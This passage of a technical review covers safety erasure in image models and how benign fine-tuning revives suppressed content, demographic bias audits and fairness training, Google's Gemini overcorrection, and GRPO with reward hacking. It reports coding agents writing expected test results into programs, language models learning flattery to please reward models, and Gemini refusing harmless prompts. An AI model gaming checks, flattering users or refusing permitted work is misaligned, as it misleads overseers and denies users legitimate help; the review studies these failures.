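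With both terms, TIFA recovered to 75.4, within a point of the original model, while the unsafe share rose from 1.0% to 1.2%. The spread term alone gave 74.5. The neighbour term alone gave 76.0, but with an unsafe share of 1.7%. So the score recovers when training preserves the spread and the neighbours, as the explanation predicts. But both terms also keep the encoder closer to its original state, and another restraint might have worked as well.

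Results on GenEval are similar. On its four easier tasks, the original model averaged 60.8, DES 56.7 and SAGE 59.8, while MACE fell to 36.2. The recovery was less complete on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where SAGE scored 75.7 on TIFA against 79.1 for the original. AlignGuard scored 75.9 there but produced three times as many unsafe pictures as SAGE (36.5% against 12.2%). All these models date from 2022, and newer image models with other text encoders may respond differently.

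### Suppressed content can return

Many users fine-tune an image model on pictures of their own, and this can undo safety training even when the pictures are harmless. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, applied ESD to a model and then fine-tuned it on pictures of Pokémon. They repeated this with different combinations of full training, which changes all the selected weights, and LoRA, which adds small matrices:

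| Safety training | Later fine-tuning | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 9.2% | 13.6% |
| Full | LoRA | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| LoRA | LoRA | 3.9% | 20.0% |

The model that was safest at the start became the least safe. One combination barely changed, though a stricter count of nude pictures still rose from 1.8% to 2.3%. With SDD, a more aggressive erasure method, the unsafe share reached as much as 70% in some runs.

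Kim and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning first moves the weights back towards their state before safety training, which would quickly reduce the loss on ordinary pictures. The timing suggests this too, since unsafe pictures became more common early in fine-tuning, before the model had picked up the Pokémon style. When they subtracted the matrices learned in fine-tuning from the original model, it produced less nudity, as one would expect if those matrices cancelled the safety training.

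Kim and colleagues credit Qi and colleagues with first showing that fine-tuning also easily compromises the safety training of chat models, and cite later evidence that this holds even for GPT-4. This is less surprising in a chat model, because refusal training teaches the model when to decline and doesn't try to remove what it knows, whereas erasure is supposed to remove the ability itself. Pokémon pictures contain no nudity for a model to relearn from, so the ability must have survived in the weights.

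Kim and colleagues' remedy, Modular LoRA, keeps the two kinds of training apart. With $W_0$ for the original weights, the final model uses

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{tune}}$$

In ordinary fine-tuning, $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$ stays attached while $\Delta W_{\text{tune}}$ is trained, so $\Delta W_{\text{tune}}$ can end up cancelling it. Modular LoRA detaches the safety matrices first, trains $\Delta W_{\text{tune}}$ on the original weights, and then adds both. Kim and colleagues report that this preserved safety better than standard fine-tuning without making the model worse at its new task. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can apply this method itself, but when people download the weights, the method depends on each user adding the safety matrices back.

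## 2022 to 2026: fairness in who and what is shown

Safety training is meant to prevent certain pictures, while fairness mostly concerns pictures that nobody would want to block, such as a portrait of a pilot. The problem becomes visible when someone generates a hundred pilots and nearly all of them are white men.

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 face portraits for each of ten occupations, with prompts that gave only the job title. To label each portrait's gender and race, they averaged the CLIP vectors of photographs of people in each self-identified group and chose the group with the closest average. They compared the results with US labour statistics for 2021. The method labelled 99% of the software developer portraits white, while 56% of American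 software developers described themselves as white. It labelled every portrait of a nurse, housekeeper or flight attendant female, although women are only a slight majority of flight attendants.

The skew partly followed status. Stable Diffusion drew most cooks as non-white and most chefs, who earn nearly twice as much, as white, although in the labour statistics a larger share of cooks than of chefs is white. The skew extended to objects, with pictures of "a front door" closer to the model's North American front doors than to its Asian or African ones 99% of the time. Rewording the prompt didn't always help, since "a white poor person" still mostly produced people with darker skin.

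Ten occupations, several of them chosen for their known imbalances, can't show how large the skew is on average. In 2023, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, in *Stable Bias*, covered 146 professions and three systems. They objected to assigning a gender to fictional people, so they had one model write a caption for each picture and another answer a question about the person's appearance, and then counted the gendered words:

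| System | Women, from captions | Women, from answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 38.0% | 37.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 33.5% | 31.1% |
| DALL-E 2 | 20.0% | 22.0% |
| US workforce in these professions | 47.0% | 47.0% |

The two methods agree closely, although only 46% of the answers contained a gendered word, compared with 98% of the captions. To study ethnicity and gender together, the researchers generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that named both and sorted them into 24 groups of similar pictures. They then checked which groups the pictures of professions resembled. All three systems under-represented marginalised identities, to different extents.

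The DALL-E 2 result is surprising because OpenAI had changed the system in July 2022 to show more variety. Bianchi and colleagues saw a range of skin tones and genders when they gave DALL-E 2 prompts about occupations, but they looked at examples from the first page of results, whereas Luccioni and colleagues counted results across many professions. The change may have had less effect than it appeared to, or it may not have applied to all the pictures in the larger study.

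### The bias amplification paradox

Both audits compare pictures with the workforce. A model learns from captioned images, though, and a model that fits its training data should reproduce the imbalance there without adding to it. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested whether Stable Diffusion does add to it. They used 62 occupations and four prompts, with 500 pictures for each combination. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification is

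$$A = |G-50| - |T-50|$$

Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones, so the model amplified the gender imbalance by 15 percentage points.

Much of this gap arises because people tend to mention gender in captions when it is unexpected. Of the training captions for female mechanics, 68% specified the gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. If ten of every 100 mechanics in the training pictures are women, about three of the women and 63 of the men have captions that don't mention gender, so women are only about 5% of the pictures captioned simply "mechanic". The prompt "a mechanic" doesn't mention gender either, so a model that responds by drawing 5% women has copied its data accurately. For engineers, the training pictures whose captions had no gendered words were 10% female, the same share that the model drew.

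Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training pictures whose captions were more and more like the prompts:

| Basis of the comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gendered words | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

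The last figure understates the amplification, because many of those captions state the gender. For captions that don't, it was 2.05 points. The model's training therefore seems to add little bias of its own. As a remedy, the researchers suggest rewriting captions so that they resemble real prompts.

This doesn't make the audits wrong. A user who asks for an engineer gets a woman 10% of the time whichever explanation is right, and comparing pictures with the workforce measures something different from comparing them with the training data. But the study shows how much an audit's results depend on the wording of the prompt. "A portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" gave mostly women. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), which studies how sampling settings affect the gender of lawyers in generated images, treats the imbalance in the training data as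 too hard to estimate and reports only how the gender balance of the images changes.

### Audits of newer models

De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, generated 28,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Their prompts named personal qualities instead of jobs, as in "a successful person". A vision-language model then described who was in each picture, what they wore, where they were and what they were doing. Men made up 81.2% of the successful people, 82.3% of the ambitious ones and 86.7% of the creative ones. The overall share of men was even higher, at 84.8%, for prompts that named the absence of a quality, such as "an unsuccessful person", so the skew toward men isn't limited to flattering descriptions.

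The scenes varied as little as the people in them. Of the pictures of success, 62.8% showed a man in a suit at an office desk. The researchers measured variety with an effective number of situations, $1/\sum_c \pi_c^2$, where $\pi_c$ is the share of pictures that show situation $c$. Ten equally common situations give 10, but if one makes up 91% of the pictures and the other nine 1% each, the result is only 1.2. The models averaged about 3.5. People who had listed typical situations for the same values reached 15.2, though each person could list several and a picture shows only one.

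A model can show a balanced mix of people on neutral prompts but not when the prompt includes a loaded word. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on neutral prompts and on prompts with nine adjectives such as "professional", "poor" and "aggressive". It calculated the normalised entropy for gender, age and race, then took the geometric mean of the three. Normalised entropy is 1 when all categories are equally common and 0 when only one appears, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.47. Stable Diffusion XL had the best score on neutral prompts, 0.82, but scored 0.29 near the bottom of its range on the adjective prompts. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.69 and 0.67 on the same two measures. Progress has also been uneven between attributes. *BiasIG* (2026) tested another set of eight models and found that most showed the sexes in fairly equal numbers but did much worse on race.

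### Why rewarding single pictures fails

A single picture can be degrading, but unfairness in who is shown is a property of many pictures together. One picture of a chief executive is not unfair just because it shows a man. The reward methods in earlier sections score one picture at a time, so they are unsuited to addressing this kind of unfairness.

Suppose a model draws chief executives as men 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. At the exact optimum under a KL penalty, training changes those odds to

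$$\frac{P(\text{man})}{P(\text{woman})} = 9 \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{man}} - r_{\text{woman}}}{\beta}\right)$$

If the reward model scores images of men and women equally, the exponential equals 1 and the share of men stays at 90%. If it scores images of men 0.5 higher and $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds become $9e \approx 24.5$ to 1 and the share of men rises to 96%. Such a gap in scores could arise if the pictures of executives that raters liked best happened to show men.

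A developer could add a bonus for women instead. A bonus of 1.1 would bring the share of women for this prompt almost exactly to 50%. But for "a nurse", where the model might already draw women 90% of the time, the same bonus would reduce men to about 1% of the pictures. The right bonus depends on the share of women the model already draws for each prompt, which can't be determined by a reward calculated from a single picture.

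### Setting the proportion

The simplest way to set a proportion is to choose the person's attributes at random before the denoiser starts. For example, a program can add "woman" to half of the prompts that leave gender open. *Ethical-Lens* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to revise prompts, then edited the finished pictures where necessary. On its measure of gender imbalance, where 0 is best, Stable Diffusion XL improved from 0.84 to 0.20, compared with 0.33 for DALL-E 3. Age imbalance fell less, from 0.94 to 0.57.

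Fair Diffusion, which Friedrich and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the random choice during denoising. For each picture, the program picks a direction, such as towards "female person" and away from "male person", with a probability the developer has set. It then adds this direction to the guidance at each step, much as Safe Latent Diffusion adds one to steer away from nudity. The method needs no training, but Chen and colleagues object that such methods slow the generation of every picture.

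Shen and colleagues (2023) changed the model itself, with a distributional alignment loss. Training generates a batch of $N$ pictures for a prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability $h_y(x_i)$ that picture $x_i$ belongs to group $y$. The program then assigns each picture a target group $y_i$ so that the batch as a whole has the desired proportions and as few pictures as possible have to change much. Leaving out a rule that skips uncertain assignments, the loss is

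$$L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log h_{y_i}(x_i)$$

In a batch with nine men and one woman and a target of half and half, the woman keeps her label, and so do the five most clearly male pictures. The other four men get the target "woman". If the classifier gives one of these four a 0.2 probability of being a woman, the picture adds $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$ to the sum. A picture that keeps the label "man" and gets a 0.95 probability of being a man adds only 0.05. The gradient goes back through the denoising steps, as in DRaFT, and further terms keep the pictures close to the originals. Shen and colleagues used this method to reduce gender and racial bias in Stable Diffusion's pictures of occupations. They also trained a model to meet an unequal target of 75% young and 25% old people.

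### Rewards for a whole group

Reinforcement learning can do something similar if each picture's reward depends on the other pictures in its batch. Fair-GRPO, the training method that Chen and colleagues propose, counts how many of $N$ pictures for a prompt fall into each category. A picture in category $k$, which has $N_k$ members, gets the base reward

$$r_k = \log\frac{N - N_k}{N_k}$$

With nine images of men and one of a woman, each image of a man gets a reward of $\log(1/9) = -2.2$ and the image of the woman gets 2.2. With five of each, every image gets zero, so the reward no longer favors either gender. For attributes with more than two categories, the method subtracts the average reward over the categories so that an equal split again gives zero. It also caps extreme values and adds a KL penalty.

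This raised the researchers' combined fairness score from 0.52 to 0.68 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, without lowering CLIPScore, and from 0.66 to 0.79 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The reward and the fairness score rose together, which the researchers take as evidence that the model didn't merely exploit the reward, but this evidence is weak because the same classifiers produced both.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, reward coverage instead of balance. For a set of $k$ pictures, they take the best score in the set for each category and add up these maxima. If every picture belongs to exactly one category, and category $d$ has probability $q_d$, the expected total is the expected number of categories that appear at least once:

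$$\sum_d \big[1-(1-q_d)^k\big]$$

With $k=1$ the reward is always 1, whatever the proportions, so it favors no particular mix. With $k=2$, a model that draws 90% men scores $0.99 + 0.19 = 1.18$, and one that draws 50% scores $0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5$, the highest possible score. A KL penalty keeps the model from reaching equal shares. For a model that starts at 90% men, the optimum is about 68% men at $\beta=0.5$ and 55% at $\beta=0.1$.

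The method credits each picture with the amount by which the set's best score for a category would fall without it. If three pictures score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for one category, the first gets 0.5 and the others get nothing. In practice, the method averages this credit over many subsets of a larger batch. Because the scores are graded, the picture closest to a rare category gets some credit even when a classifier would assign no picture to that category. Under Fair-GRPO's counting, by contrast, no picture gets the reward for an empty category.

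Onoda and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on neutral prompts about people and tested it on 200 occupations, generating 16 pictures for each. The fairness score in the table is 1 if five perceived racial categories are equally common across all the pictures and 0 if only one appears. Neither of the two judges was used to compute the training reward.

| Method | Fairness, vision-language judge | Fairness, face classifier | Match with prompt (CLIP) |
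|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness training | 0.286 | 0.494 | 0.222 |
| Reward for single pictures ($k=1$) | 0.285 | 0.521 | 0.218 |
| Reward from counts, as in Fair-GRPO | 0.385 | 0.561 | 0.222 |
| Weak Guidance, without retraining | 0.612 | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Max@K | 0.644 | 0.771 | 0.225 |

The single-picture reward barely changed the model, as the formula predicts. Weak Guidance comes close to Max@K on fairness, but its pictures match the prompts much less well. The count-based row is the researchers' own version of the idea behind Fair-GRPO, a competing method, so Fair-GRPO itself may perform better.

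These scores pool the pictures for all 200 occupations, so they can hide imbalance within a single prompt. A model that drew every chief executive as a man and every nurse as a woman would score perfectly on gender over those two prompts. The gains were smaller within single prompts. After training, all five categories appeared among the 16 pictures for 19% of occupations, up from 9%, compared with an expected 86% for a model that drew each category with equal probability. The improvements were smaller still on FLUX.1-dev. Like other preference training, the method also can't add a category that the model never draws.

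### What went wrong with Gemini

All these methods need a target, and a target can be applied to the wrong prompts, as happened with Google's Gemini chatbot in February 2024. Google had added image generation, including images of people, to Gemini at the start of the month. Users soon posted images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gemini apparently refused to draw white people, as Gizmodo (2024) reported. Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke", according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024).

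Google stopped Gemini from generating people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published on 23 February, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, acknowledged that some pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive". He gave two causes, which are quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. Google had tried to make Gemini show a range of people, but this "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. He denied that Google had wanted it to refuse to depict any particular group. In August 2024 Google began letting some paying users generate people again, with a newer image model, Imagen 3.

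Simple arithmetic illustrates the first cause. If a system aims for equal shares of five racial categories whatever the prompt, four in five of the German soldiers it shows for 1943 won't be white. Onoda and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which they consider suitable for occupations but not for prompts whose context implies a particular group.

### Four possible targets

**Equal shares** for each group are the usual target in the research, partly because they are easy to measure. There is also a moral case for them. Bianchi and colleagues cite psychological research in which repeated exposure to stereotyped images, real or fake, predicts discrimination, and a picture of an imaginary pilot doesn't have to reflect the labour market. But the shares depend on which categories are chosen. With five racial categories each gets 20%, with seven each gets about 14%, and people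 outside the list get nothing.

Matching **real-world shares** avoids this arbitrariness and gives viewers an accurate impression of a profession. It also preserves any injustice that produced those shares and requires choosing a country and year. Most audits use US figures, which are probably irrelevant to a user in Lagos who asks for an image of a doctor.

**Historical accuracy** matters when the prompt names a real time and place, because people may take the picture as a claim about the past. It is little help with a prompt like "a doctor", which names neither. Even in a historical scene, accuracy can conflict with what the user wants, for example if a theatre director asks for a Black actress as a medieval queen.

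**The user's intent** should settle that case, and it is the target closest to prompt fidelity. Anyone who asks for a woman, a Viking or a mixed group should get one. Early Stable Diffusion failed even at this when a request went against a stereotype. When prompted for an African man and his mansion, it drew a simple hut or a broken building. Intent is a limited target because most prompts express none about who should be shown. For example, someone who types "a chief executive" may not have thought about gender.

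A reasonable order is to follow explicit requests first, then whatever the context implies, and to use a general proportion only for what is still unspecified. On this view, Gemini's mistake was to apply the general proportion too early. This order leaves open whether that proportion should be equal or realistic. Audits can't be used to settle the question, because they only measure the distance from a target that somebody has already chosen.

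### One picture and one paragraph

Language models have the same kind of bias. If a chatbot writes a thousand stories about surgeons, the share of surgeons who are women is a property of the whole set, so a reward that scores each story separately can't set it either.

A language model asked what a surgeon looks like can answer that surgeons vary and give the proportions, which an image model cannot do. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues make the same point about values, noting that a language model can describe several forms of success in one reply, while an image model has to pick one scene. An image service can partly make up for this by returning four different pictures for each prompt, but the user will probably keep only one.

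## 2025 to 2026: large-scale reinforcement learning and reward hacking

Fair-GRPO is one of many variants of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that image researchers adopted from language-model training in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed GRPO for mathematics problems. It became widely known in January 2025 through DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Two groups published versions for image models in May 2025. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes "explosive growth" in this research since then, including work on video, speech and 3D objects.

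Reinforcement learning for language models had often used PPO, an algorithm that trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops this network, as Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*. For each prompt, the model produces a group of outputs, and the advantage of output $i$ is its reward $r_i$ compared with the rest of the group:

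$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Suppose the model generates four pictures for "three red cups", and the only correct one gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. Then $\mu$ is 0.25 and $s$ is 0.43, so the correct picture has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. As in DDPO, training then makes the steps that produced the correct picture more probable and the steps that produced the others less probable.

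DDPO already normalised rewards and clipped its updates, so the algorithm for image models changed only slightly, and less than the scale of training. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DDPO and DPOK became unstable when trained on more than about 100 prompts, while its own method was trained on more than 10,000.

If every picture in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on training. Suppose each group has 24 pictures and only a correct picture earns a reward. A model that correctly draws three cups 20% of the time will produce at least one correct picture in 99.5% of groups, but a model that does so 1% of the time will produce one in only 21% of groups. GRPO therefore also depends on what the model can already do.

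### Making a deterministic sampler explore

Flow-matching models usually add no fresh noise during generation, so the starting noise completely determines the picture. This is a problem for GRPO, which needs random variation to discover better pictures and a probability for each step. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved both problems by adding noise during training. With $t=1$ at the noise end, a step of size $h$ becomes

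$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v - \frac{h\,\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\;\xi, \qquad \hat\epsilon = x_t + (1-t)\,v$$

where $v$ is the predicted velocity, $\hat\epsilon$ is the implied estimate of the noise in the picture, and $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The first two terms are the ordinary step. The third removes some extra noise and the fourth replaces it with new noise, so the amount of noise stays about the same.

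For example, noise has a weight of 0.5 halfway through generation, and an ordinary step of size 0.1 reduces this to 0.4. With $\sigma_t = 0.7$, the random sampler reduces the old noise to 0.35 and adds new noise of size 0.22. Their combined size is $\sqrt{0.35^2+0.22^2} \approx 0.41$, close to the intended 0.4. As the steps get smaller, the random sampler's distribution of images approaches the original sampler's at every noise level. Each step is now Gaussian, so its probability and DPOK's KL penalty are easy to calculate.

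Liu and colleagues set the noise variance to $\sigma_t^2 = a^2\,t/(1-t)$. Rewards rose slowly with $a=0.1$ and faster as $a$ increased to 0.7, but far too much noise ruined the pictures and left nothing to reward. At $a=0.7$, the variance is about a quarter of that in Adjoint Matching's memoryless schedule. The finished picture therefore still depends partly on the starting noise, and even perfect training wouldn't quite reach the optimum that the KL-penalised formula describes. Xue and colleagues give every picture in a group the same starting noise, because different starting noises had made their video training unstable.

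Generating the training pictures takes up much of the training time. Liu and colleagues generated them in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. The 10-step pictures have blurred details and shifted colours, but GRPO only needs them to show which pictures in a group are better. After training, the model uses 40 steps again.

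### Near-perfect scores on counts and lettering

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the GenEval detector as the source of reward. For counting, a picture with $N$ objects where the prompt asked for $N_{\text{ref}}$ earns

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

so two cups instead of three earn 0.67 and one cup earns 0.33. This partial credit lets a group without a single correct picture still push the model in the right direction.

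A separate run trained the model to write given words on a sign. The reward was 1 minus the ratio of single-letter corrections needed to the length of the requested text, with a minimum of 0. A sign that reads "BAKRY" instead of "BAKERY" earns $1 - 1/6 = 0.83$.

| Task | Before | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 63% | 95% |
| Counting | 50% | 95% |
| Relative position | 24% | 99% |
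| Attribute binding | 52% | 86% |
| Lettering | 59% | 92% |

GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal model, scored 84% on GenEval. The 92% figure for lettering is the average reward, not the share of signs without mistakes.

The same detector supplied the reward and the GenEval score, and the training prompts came from the same templates as the test prompts, with duplicates removed. Part of the gain could therefore come from drawing objects in a way the detector recognises. But the model also improved on kinds and numbers of objects that were not in its training. On 20 kinds of object left out of training, its score rose from 64% to 90%. After training on two to four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. GRPO also beat several versions of DPO and reward-weighted training on the same tasks. The second-best method was a version of DPO that kept collecting new pictures from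 the model during training.

GRPO has also been used on released models such as Qwen-Image, where it was the short final stage of training. Released models have influenced research in turn. For example, Liu and colleagues took their lettering measure from the technical report on Seedream 2.0, an image model from ByteDance. Ma and colleagues still list fragile rewards, the difficulty of exploring so many possible images, and unstable training among the obstacles to practical use.

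### What a program can check in a picture

GRPO worked well for language models partly because programs can check many of their answers, for example by comparing a sum with the correct result or running code against tests. For images, only counts, positions, colours and lettering can be checked in a similar way, and a neural network must first identify them in the picture. Training on GenEval's scores can therefore penalise a model for correct pictures when GenEval's detector makes a mistake.

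These checks also cover only a small part of the picture, so three cups with melted handles still count as three cups. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap for text. A checker that tests only the final answer can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess, and coding agents sometimes write the expected test results directly into their programs. The gap can matter more for images, because the user sees the whole picture, whereas a correct sum is useful even if the reasoning behind it was poor.

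### Hong and colleagues on Janus-Pro

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward but makes the pictures worse. The most detailed study of it in image generation is *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, January 2026). The study uses Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model rather than a diffusion model, which generates a picture token by token, as a language model generates text. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) describes several other uses of GRPO on autoregressive image models.

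Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro with four rewards: HPS, which predicts human preferences; GDino, an object detector; ORM, a multimodal model that checks whether a picture matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and GDino. They planned about 3,000 training steps and tracked eight scores during each run.

Training mainly raised the scores closest to the reward. With HPS, the preference and aesthetic scores rose while agreement with the prompt fell, and the scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. With GDino or ORM, the model's reward rose while its preference and aesthetic scores fell. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not improve consistently under any reward.

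The pictures changed to fit the rewards. HPS led to vivid, oversaturated scenes, while GDino and ORM led to simple compositions around the requested objects. All four rewards also led to distorted objects, including misshapen tennis rackets, extra limbs, and a human body with a bear's head.

The researchers also tested the larger version of Janus-Pro, with seven billion parameters, on WISE. In this benchmark, GPT-4o rates how well pictures fit prompts that require some general knowledge, how realistic they are, and how attractive they are:

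| Training reward | Fit with prompt | Realism | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| GDino | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ORM | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

HPS made the pictures more attractive but less realistic, which fits the pattern. However, ORM and the combined reward improved all three ratings, and every reward did so with the one-billion-parameter version. A model can improve on average and still draw distorted objects.

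To find out why training didn't remove the distortions, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one distorted and one undistorted picture for the same prompt. They then checked which picture each scorer preferred, counting a tie as half right:

| Scorer | Prefers undistorted | Tie | Prefers distorted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
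| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did little better than chance. GDino's accuracy was similar, but because it gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. When its scores differed, the undistorted picture scored higher 78% of the time. Under GRPO, a tie neither discourages nor encourages distortion. The aesthetic score is worse because it was higher for the distorted picture in most pairs.

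ArtifactReward is the researchers' own remedy. They ask a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic flaws and use its probability of answering "no" as the reward. A program refined the wording of the question using about 200 labelled pictures. This tuning gave ArtifactReward an advantage in the test, because the other scorers were designed for a different purpose.

### The same failure in diffusion and flow-matching models

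Xue and colleagues provide matching evidence from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX, a flow-matching model. They trained each with GRPO on version 2.1 of HPS, either alone or together with CLIP similarity:

| Model | Training reward | HPS | CLIP | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.421 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPS | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.521 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPS and CLIP | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.522 |
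| FLUX | None | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| FLUX | HPS | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| FLUX | HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

Training FLUX on HPS alone raised its HPS score but made it worse at following prompts. The researchers also describe an unnatural, "oily" look in pictures from models trained this way.

The same reward improved the weaker model's GenEval score by ten points and lowered the stronger model's by almost ten. Similarly, HPS training raised realism in the small version of Janus-Pro and lowered it in the large one. This is probably because HPS can detect the obvious faults of a weak model, so removing them improves both the score and the picture. A stronger model has fewer of these faults, so most further gains in its score probably come from the reward model's own biases.

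These experiments measure distorted objects less directly than the study of Janus-Pro does. But Wang and colleagues list duplicated objects and asymmetrical faces among the known results of reward hacking in visual generators, along with oversaturated colours and gigantic text that satisfies a reward for lettering.

### How the damage grows with training

Gao, Schulman and Hilton drew the best-known curves of this kind for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they trained a language model against one of the smaller reward models, its score from that model kept rising, while its score from the large model rose and then fell.

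Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, report the beginning of a similar curve for images. They trained an image model on CLIP similarity alone and recorded how other scores changed:

| Training steps | CLIP | HPS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | −0.08% |
| 300 | +6.56% | −2.58% |
| 400 | +7.27% | −2.78% |

HPS barely fell over the first half of the gain in CLIP score, but it fell much more over the second half. HPS has biases of its own and is a poor substitute for human judgment, so a fall in HPS doesn't prove that people would like the pictures less.

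*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* describes visual models as more prone to reward hacking than language models. One plausible reason is that a prompt leaves most of an image unspecified, so training can change colour, lighting and texture to raise the reward without contradicting the prompt. Language models have comparable shortcuts. Wang and colleagues describe how these models learn to write longer answers or agree with the user because reward models tend to give both higher scores.

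### Diversity collapse

Without a KL penalty, a model can also earn the highest reward by generating nearly the same image every time, even if that image scores only slightly higher than others.

Suppose a model draws a scene in ten equally common styles, and one style earns 0.1 more reward than the others. Under the KL-penalised optimum, the share of that style depends on $\beta$. The last column gives the effective number of styles, the sum-of-squares measure that De Rosa Palmini and colleagues applied to situations:

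| $\beta$ | Share of the favoured style | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 8.4 |
| 0.02 | 94% | 1.1 |
| 0 | 100% | 1 |

When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noises gave nearly identical results. They show examples but don't measure the loss of variety. The Adjoint Matching experiments measured it for other training methods. DRaFT-1 lost about half of the original variety, and Adjoint Matching, with its KL penalty, lost about a third at most.

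A language model can lose variety too, but many questions have one correct answer, and giving it every time is an advantage. An image prompt such as "a cup on a table", however, has many correct pictures.

### KL penalties

The KL penalty is the remedy with the best evidence. Liu and colleagues trained with and without it, then measured image quality on a separate set of varied prompts. DeQA, in the table below, is a model that rates visible damage such as blur and broken textures.

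| Training | Score on the trained task | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 95% | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 95% | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Lettering, no penalty | 93% | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Lettering, with penalty | 92% | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
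| PickScore, with penalty | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

For GenEval and lettering, the penalty preserved most of the image quality with almost no loss of performance on the trained task, although training took longer. The researchers conclude that the penalty does more than stop training early. For language models, by contrast, Gao and colleagues had found that it worked much like early stopping. The two studies used measures too different to show whether the penalty affects image and text models differently.

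However, the table doesn't rule out distorted objects. In the test with 202 pairs, DeQA scored the undistorted picture higher only 51% of the time, and the aesthetic score did worse than chance. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that reward hacking still occurred for some prompts.

Xue and colleagues leave the penalty out by default because it made little difference to their results. This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence for the penalty. With PickScore, dropping it reduced variety but not average quality, and scores for single pictures don't measure variety.

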